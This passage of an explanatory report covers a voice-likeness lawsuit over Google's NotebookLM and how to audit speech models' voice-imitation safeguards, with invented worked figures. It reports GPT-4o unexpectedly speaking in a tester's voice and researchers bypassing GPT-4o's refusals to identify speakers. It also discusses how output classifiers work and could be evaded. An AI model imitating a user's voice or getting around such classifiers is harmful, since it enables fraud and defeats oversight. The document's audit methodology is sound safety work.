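| Listener evidence | Former colleagues and at least one reviewer thought of Greene. Other listeners named other people. The share of listeners who think of Greene is unknown. |
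| Acoustic evidence | A company consulted by Greene reported 53–60% on a scale from −100% to 100%. The complaint gives no error rates and no comparison with Google's actor. |
| Provenance | Google says it hired and paid a professional actor. The complaint contains no training-data list or session record. |
| Legal status | A federal court returned the case to California in July 2026. The state court overruled Google's demurrer in October. Neither ruling decided the facts. |
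| Resemblance noticed | Established for some listeners |
| Listeners deceived | Reported, about licensing. No evidence that they thought Greene had read the scripts. |
| Deliberate imitation | Alleged and denied |
| Recordings used | Alleged and denied |

The editor should date each change and keep the earlier version. For example, if Google provided the actor's contract and session files, the editor would update the provenance entry but leave the listener evidence as it was, because people would still have heard a resemblance.

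### A blind test with decoy voices

A fairly cheap study could improve Greene's listener evidence. The organisers would recruit people who listened to *Morning Edition* when he presented it, and play each of them one 30-second clip. They would ask each listener whether the voice reminded them of anybody, without offering names or mentioning the lawsuit. At the end they would ask whether the listener had heard of the case or used NotebookLM, and analyse those answers separately.

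Eight voices should be enough:

- the NotebookLM host
- the actor Google hired, if Google supplies recordings
- a clone of Greene, made with his permission
- five decoys, who are men of similar age, accent and pitch with a relaxed radio delivery

Somebody who doesn't work for either side should choose the decoys. Leo Laporte would be a good decoy, since some listeners thought the host was him. The organisers should clone the actor and the decoys too, so that the host isn't the only synthetic voice, and check that cloning hasn't changed their voices much. All the clips should have the same script, length, loudness and frequency balance, and the script should avoid the subjects Greene covers.

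The organisers also need to check that the host doesn't stand out for some other reason. They could ask people who have never heard Greene to pick the voice that best fits the description "American public-radio presenter". If the decoys are good, each of the eight voices should get about one eighth of the choices. If half of the listeners choose the host, the decoys don't sound enough like radio presenters, and the main test would exaggerate the resemblance to Greene.

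With 200 listeners per voice, the test needs 1,600 people, and a result of 30% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The table shows two invented sets of results.

| Voice | Listeners who name Greene, first scenario | Listeners who name Greene, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of Greene | 45% | 45% |
| NotebookLM host | 30% | 30% |
| Google's actor | 28% | 4% |
| Average decoy | 3% | 3% |

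The clone shows how often these listeners name Greene when a voice is made from his recordings. If they rarely named him for the clone, a low rate for the host would mean little.

In both scenarios, the host reminds people of Greene far more often than similar presenters do, which would be good evidence that the resemblance is specific to him. In the first, the actor also sounds like Greene, which could explain the resemblance without Google having used Greene's recordings. Casting notes might then show whether the imitation was deliberate. In the second, the voice became more like Greene's between the actor's session and the finished product. Google's engineers might have trained on his programmes, adjusted the voice with him in mind, or changed its style for unrelated reasons, and only their records could show which.

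## Auditing safety claims about speech models

In the disputes over NotebookLM and Sky, a company chose a voice and people later thought it sounded like somebody else. A speech model can also produce a voice that nobody chose, including the voice of the person talking to it. Developers publish claims about how well they prevent this. To judge these claims, an auditor needs to know which test clips had a documented origin and which relied on somebody noticing a resemblance.

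### Unauthorized voice generation

Unauthorized voice generation happens when a speech model speaks in a voice that its developer has not approved for that conversation. A user may cause it deliberately, for example by uploading a clip of another person and asking for a message in that person's voice, which could be used for fraud. It can also happen by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, describes rare cases in testing where the model imitated the user's voice.

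OpenAI published a recording of one such case, in which the user was a red teamer, someone who tests a system by trying to make it misbehave. According to heise online's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests*, the model responds with a firm "No!" and then continues in the red teamer's voice. Listeners disagreed about what they were hearing in the OpenAI forum thread *ChatGPT unexpectedly began speaking in a user's cloned voice during testing*. One identified the "No!" as the AI, and another replied that the female voice after it was the AI too. A reviewer who hears both sides of a conversation on one track could mistake a good imitation for the user speaking again. A transcript wouldn't help, because it doesn't record whose voice was used.

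The cause is probably how these models generate speech. GPT-4o produces audio piece by piece, basing each piece on everything before it, including the user's speech, so it can continue in the user's voice. Older voice assistants used a "cascade" of three programs. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third program read the reply aloud. The third program never received the user's audio, so it could not copy the user's voice.

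*The Model Hears You* (He, Qi et al., 2025) argues that developers should still consider cascades for applications that don't need to hear tone of voice. It bases this on the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the information it needs. The paper's main concern is models that infer a speaker's identity or emotions, but a cascade would also prevent accidental imitation. However, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the company's own cascaded system as slow and stilted, and notes that information could be lost between the programs.

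### How an output classifier compares voices

OpenAI used two safeguards for GPT-4o. It trained the model on ideal responses in preset voices, which it had created with voice actors. It also built a separate output classifier that checks the model's speech during generation and blocks it if the speaker doesn't match the chosen preset.

The card doesn't explain how the classifier makes that comparison. A simple version could work like this:

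1. Before release, the developer calculates speaker embeddings for many recordings of each preset voice and averages them.
2. During a conversation, the classifier calculates an embedding for the last few seconds of the model's speech.
3. It measures the cosine similarity between that embedding and the average for the chosen preset.
4. It stops the audio if the similarity falls below a cutoff.

Suppose the classifier blocks any output that scores below 0.70. The preset voice might normally score 0.92, and an imitation of a user who sounds nothing like the preset might score 0.20, so the classifier would separate them easily. But an imitation of a user who happens to sound like the preset might score 0.75 and pass. A cutoff of 0.80 would catch that imitation, though it might also block laughter or whispering in the preset voice.

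The classifier also has to decide quickly. Embeddings of longer stretches of speech are more reliable, but a classifier that waits for three seconds of audio may let the user hear nearly three seconds of the wrong voice.

A developer could also compare the output with the user's voice, which would target imitation more directly. This would require computing an embedding for every user, which might legally count as collecting a voiceprint. He and colleagues explain that Illinois requires companies to get informed written consent before collecting voiceprints.

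### What "100% of meaningful deviations" means

OpenAI reported that its classifier caught "100% of meaningful deviations from the system voice" in internal tests and concluded that the remaining risk was minimal. It also published two figures for each language group.

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

Recall is the share of violations that the classifier catches, so a recall of 1.0 means it missed none. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

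The card doesn't define "meaningful". Ignoring a cough or a brief wobble is reasonable, but the result then depends on who decides which deviations count. Suppose 200 clips depart from the preset voice and staff consider 150 of them meaningful. If the classifier catches those 150 and 20 of the other 50, it catches 100% of meaningful deviations but only 85% of all deviations. If staff already know which clips the classifier missed, they could also produce a 100% result unintentionally, by deciding that those deviations were too slight to matter.

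The test clips were of three kinds, and the evidence for their origin differs.

| Clip | How the tester knows it is a violation |
|---|---|
| Speech in another preset voice | The settings show which preset produced it |
| A recording of a human | The recording didn't come from the model |
| The model using a voice from the prompt | Logs show that the model produced the audio, but a person or program had to notice the imitation |

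The first two kinds have a reliable ground truth that doesn't depend on anyone's hearing. They are probably also fairly easy for the classifier, because most people don't sound much like a given preset. The third kind is the failure that OpenAI had observed, and its ground truth is the weakest. An imitation that nobody noticed can't have been in the test. OpenAI doesn't say how it found the imitations, and if the classifier had found some of them, it would almost certainly catch them again.

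The GPT-4o system card doesn't say how many clips there were either. A test with 10,000 human recordings and five imitations could produce the same 100% as one with five human recordings and 10,000 imitations, but only the second would be strong evidence about imitation. More than 100 external red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested GPT-4o over about four months. They probably had many conversations with it, but those may have included few imitations, since OpenAI calls imitations rare.

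The precision and recall figures measure performance "over a conversation", so a classifier that ended a call after 20 seconds of imitation might count as having caught the violation, even though the user heard all 20 seconds.

### The rule of three

A test without any misses doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

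(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table compares it with the exact answer.

| Cases with no misses | 3/*n* | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

Readers can't interpret OpenAI's recall of 1.0 without knowing how many imitations it tested. With 30 imitations, that recall would be compatible with a true miss rate of nearly one in ten, while with 3,000 the miss rate would very probably be below one in a thousand.

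The rule applies to independent cases, which may be far fewer than the number of clips. Suppose 300 imitations come from only 10 users, and the classifier tends to catch either all or none of a given user's clips. The test then contains closer to 10 independent cases than 300, and the upper limit is about 26%. A single miss also raises the limit, from 1% to about 1.6% for 300 independent cases.

How much a miss rate matters depends on how often the model produces an unauthorized voice. Suppose people have 10 million voice conversations a week and the model imitates the user in one out of 10,000, or 1,000 conversations. At a miss rate of 1%, 10 of those imitations would go undetected each week, and at 9.5%, 95 would.

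### Why precision falls when violations are rare

Precision depends on how common violations are in the test. OpenAI doesn't give that proportion, so assume that the English test had 10,000 conversations and half of them contained a violation. With a recall of 1.0, the classifier raised 5,000 correct alarms. If these were 96% of all its alarms, there were also about 208 false ones:

false-alarm rate = 208 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 4.2%

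Now apply the same classifier to a million real conversations, of which one in 10,000 contains a violation.

| | With a violation | Without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alarms | 100 | about 41,660 |

Only 100 of about 41,760 alarms are correct, a precision of 0.24%. The classifier is as good at comparing voices as before, but there are far more ordinary conversations for it to get wrong.

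The answer depends heavily on how common violations were in the test. If a tenth of the test conversations had contained a violation, the false-alarm rate would be 0.46% and the precision in real use about 2.1%. If violations had been as rare in the test as in real use, the precision of 0.96 would hold in real use too. OpenAI would presumably have noticed if it was cutting off 4% of ordinary conversations, so the real false-alarm rate may well have been lower.

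Low precision isn't necessarily dangerous, because a false alarm only ends a conversation that could have continued. OpenAI describes this as a usability problem and says it happened more often than necessary in languages other than English. One possible reason is that a voice's similarity score can drop when the speaker changes language, as it did in Xu and colleagues' tests. Precision matters more if someone uses the alarms as data. In the example above, counting every alarm as a violation would overstate the number of violations by a factor of about 400.

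### Voice disclosures in 2026

Newer system cards contain less numerical evidence about imitation than the 2024 one. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) covers the voice models now used in ChatGPT Voice, which can listen and speak at the same time. Internal and external red teamers tested them for impersonation, among other risks. OpenAI reports that early testing found voice cloning and impersonation to be "policy-compliant by default", so it concentrated on other problems, such as emotional reliance and self-harm.

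This claim is stronger than the one about GPT-4o in one respect. The red teamers tested the models without system-level safeguards, so no classifier could catch a mistake. But OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts they made or in which languages, and it doesn't update the classifier's precision and recall. If there were 30 independent attempts and none succeeded, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate would still be 9.5%.

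It's also unclear which failure the red teamers tested for. A model that refuses requests for impersonations is following the policy, but that is little evidence about whether it will start imitating the user's voice unprompted. The card's numerical tests don't answer this, since they concern unsafe content. OpenAI also chose difficult prompts for them and warns that the results don't reflect how often problems occur in real use.

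In its launch announcement, OpenAI says that GPT-Live uses predefined voices and has safeguards to prevent it from imitating a real person. At the end of July the company added SynthID, a watermark that software can detect, to supported audio. A watermark can help a fraud investigator show that a clip came from OpenAI's system, but it doesn't show whether the system was supposed to be using that voice.

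Two later changes limit how far the July card applies. In September the company made GPT-Live-1 available to other developers with an option for custom voices, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. The approved voice may therefore no longer be one of the nine in ChatGPT, and good results for those nine might not carry over to custom voices. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a newer card for GPT-Live-1.1. The older Advanced Voice is still in use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT's Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026) reports that it will disappear from ChatGPT's settings on 11 December, but that video and screen sharing will still use it for now.

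Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) reports no result on voice imitation. It gives scores for conversation, reasoning about audio and using other software, and its safety policies cover harmful content such as hate speech and dangerous instructions. For risks and mitigations, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the model on which Flash Live is based. Google may have tested voice imitation without reporting it here, but outsiders have no figure to check.

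Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) describes a text-to-speech model that can clone a voice from a clip of 5 to 60 seconds. Customers use it to imitate voices, so a voice is unauthorized if its owner hasn't agreed. Microsoft requires customers to apply for access and to upload a recorded consent statement from the speaker along with the clip. A customer could cheat by having one person record the consent and uploading a clip of another. Detecting this requires judging whether both recordings are of the same person, and the card gives no miss or false-alarm rate for that judgement.

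### Tests of voice drift

Researchers working with open models have published more specific figures on voice drift, a change in the model's voice during or between responses. Drift is a broader problem than imitation, since the model's voice can depart from the approved one without sounding more like the user's.

*Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (2026) describes how the voices of Qwen3-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, drifted after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The researchers compared the model's answers with the average embedding of each voice's answers to written questions. When the questions were in spoken English, the similarity fell from 0.995 to 0.81 for one voice and to 0.74 for another, Aiden. The original model kept Aiden's voice on the same spoken questions (0.994), so the fine-tuning caused the drift.

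Adding spoken questions to the training data stopped the drift when the researchers trained on one female and one male speaker per language. With only one speaker per language, the same change made the voice drift when the model answered written English questions and when it read aloud. An auditor could therefore miss the original drift by testing only written questions, or miss the new drift by testing only spoken ones.

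A model's voice can also drift during long conversations. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), which introduces an open speech model from Nvidia, reports that similarity to the reference voice fell from 0.757 to 0.685 over longer contexts. The model had not heard these voices in training, and the developers think that copying an unfamiliar voice, rather than long conversations in general, was the main reason for the fall. This is somewhat reassuring about preset voices, but less so about custom ones. An auditor also can't tell from a 0.07 fall in an embedding score whether a listener would notice the change.

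Drift can happen even within a single utterance. *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (2026) proposes cutting an utterance into overlapping segments, measuring the similarity between them and asking a language model to judge whether the speaker has drifted. People checked the drift labels used to evaluate this method, which is appropriate because the aim is to detect changes in the *perceived* speaker. A safety classifier also needs to compare each segment with the approved voice, because if the voice changes slowly enough, each segment can closely resemble the one before it even though the last sounds nothing like the first.

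### Reasons for testing internally

Developers have some good reasons to run these tests themselves and publish little about them. The most realistic test clips are recordings of users, who didn't agree to have their voices released. For its GPT-Live safety tests, OpenAI used audio only from people who had chosen to share it, and took steps to remove personal information. Removing that information can't fully anonymise a clip used to test voice imitation, because the voice has to stay recognisable. Publishing the classifier's cutoff, or the clips it misses, could also help someone get around it. Only the developer can easily switch off the classifier to test the model without it.

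These are reasons to withhold recordings and technical details, but not the number of cases. An attacker gains nothing useful from learning that a test contained 412 imitations from 90 speakers in 12 languages. A developer could also publish its definition of a meaningful deviation and the proportion of violations in the test without revealing anybody's voice. It could pay speakers who agree to have their clips published, so that outsiders have some to examine.

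He and colleagues make a similar complaint about audio models in general. They found that developers of closed models often test for safety risks but don't release what others need to repeat the tests on new models, while many open benchmarks omit such tests. Their own experiment shows why outside testing matters. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice, and the 2024 card reports 98% accuracy on requests it should refuse. He and colleagues asked it to identify 12 public figures, using clips from after its training cutoff and excluding those it could identify from a transcript. With their prompts, it refused 1.5% to 16.1% of the time, depending on the person.

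Both figures could be accurate for the prompts used. He and colleagues were looking for prompts that would get around the refusals, and they may have tested a different version of the model. But a reader who had seen only the 98% would have thought the safeguard much harder to bypass than it was, and the 100% for unauthorized voices could be misleading in the same way.

### An audit in steps

The procedure below assumes that the auditor can send audio to the classifier and see its verdicts. All the figures are invented.

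A safety claim should be specific enough to be proved false, for example: "If the model speaks in a voice other than the selected preset for at least one second, the classifier stops it within two more seconds, in at least 99% of cases." The auditor and developer should agree in advance on the tolerance for whispers, laughter and changes of language. They also need a separate claim about how often the model produces the wrong voice. Showing with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations would take about 30,000 independent conversations without any cases.

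The auditor should build test cases in which the source of every voice is known. The auditor hires speakers, records them talking to the model, and saves the model's audio on a separate track. To create a violation, the auditor clones a speaker's voice, has the clone speak part of the model's reply, and sends the result to the classifier. The records then show whose voice it is and exactly when it begins. Some clips should switch to the cloned voice in the middle of a sentence, and others should drift into it gradually. The test should also include background noise, echoes and interruptions, because OpenAI saw anecdotal evidence that they made GPT-4o's safeguards less robust.

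Artificial violations may be easier or harder to catch than the model's own mistakes, so auditors should look for natural cases too. But if one conversation in 10,000 contains an imitation, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including any. Auditors can improve the odds by using an embedding model to find the conversations in which the output sounds most like the user, then having people listen to those. The listeners should also hear a random sample of the rest, in case the embedding model misses some imitations.

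**The right listeners depend on the harm.** Records are enough to show that a staged clip uses the wrong voice, but testing whether it would fool or disturb anyone requires listeners. For bank fraud, these should be strangers; for a fake call to a parent, they should be people who know the speaker well. If the harm is the shock of hearing an assistant use your own voice, the speakers themselves have to judge. Jaggy and colleagues' results suggest that their answers may differ from other people's.

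Listeners shouldn't know which clips contain a staged imitation or which ones the classifier blocked. They should hear the model's ordinary output and the suspected imitations mixed in random order, at the same loudness and length. Anyone who decides whether a deviation is meaningful must do so before seeing the classifier's result.

Some of the speakers should naturally resemble the preset voice, because the classifier is most likely to miss imitations of these speakers. They also give the listening test a baseline, as the decoys would in the proposed test of Greene's claim. Suppose listeners think they hear the user in 60% of suspected imitations. If they also think so for 5% of ordinary output, the model has probably imitated the user. If they think so for about 55%, the user already sounded like the preset, and the 60% is weak evidence of imitation.

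Auditors should report errors by language and accent. The 2024 card gives a single figure for all languages except English, which could hide a serious problem in one of them. The table shows how an auditor might report misses, with each case from a different speaker.

| Speakers | Staged imitations | Missed | Miss rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, American accents | 600 | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |
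| English, Nigerian accents | 300 | 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Spanish | 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| Yoruba | 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| All | 1,260 | 3 | 0.24% | 0.6% |

Taken together, these results support the claim that the classifier catches at least 99% of violations, but the results for speakers with Nigerian accents don't, because the miss rate could be as high as 2.6%. The Yoruba result shows no misses but is the least certain, and the auditor would need about 300 cases without a miss to bring the upper limit on its miss rate down to 1%. The report should include a similar table for false alarms in ordinary conversations, along with an estimate of how rare violations are, so that readers can work out the classifier's precision in real use.

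The Qwen3-Omni results show that modest fine-tuning can disturb a previously stable voice. Each new model version, preset or custom voice should therefore get at least a shorter version of the audit, with spoken and written questions and some long conversations.
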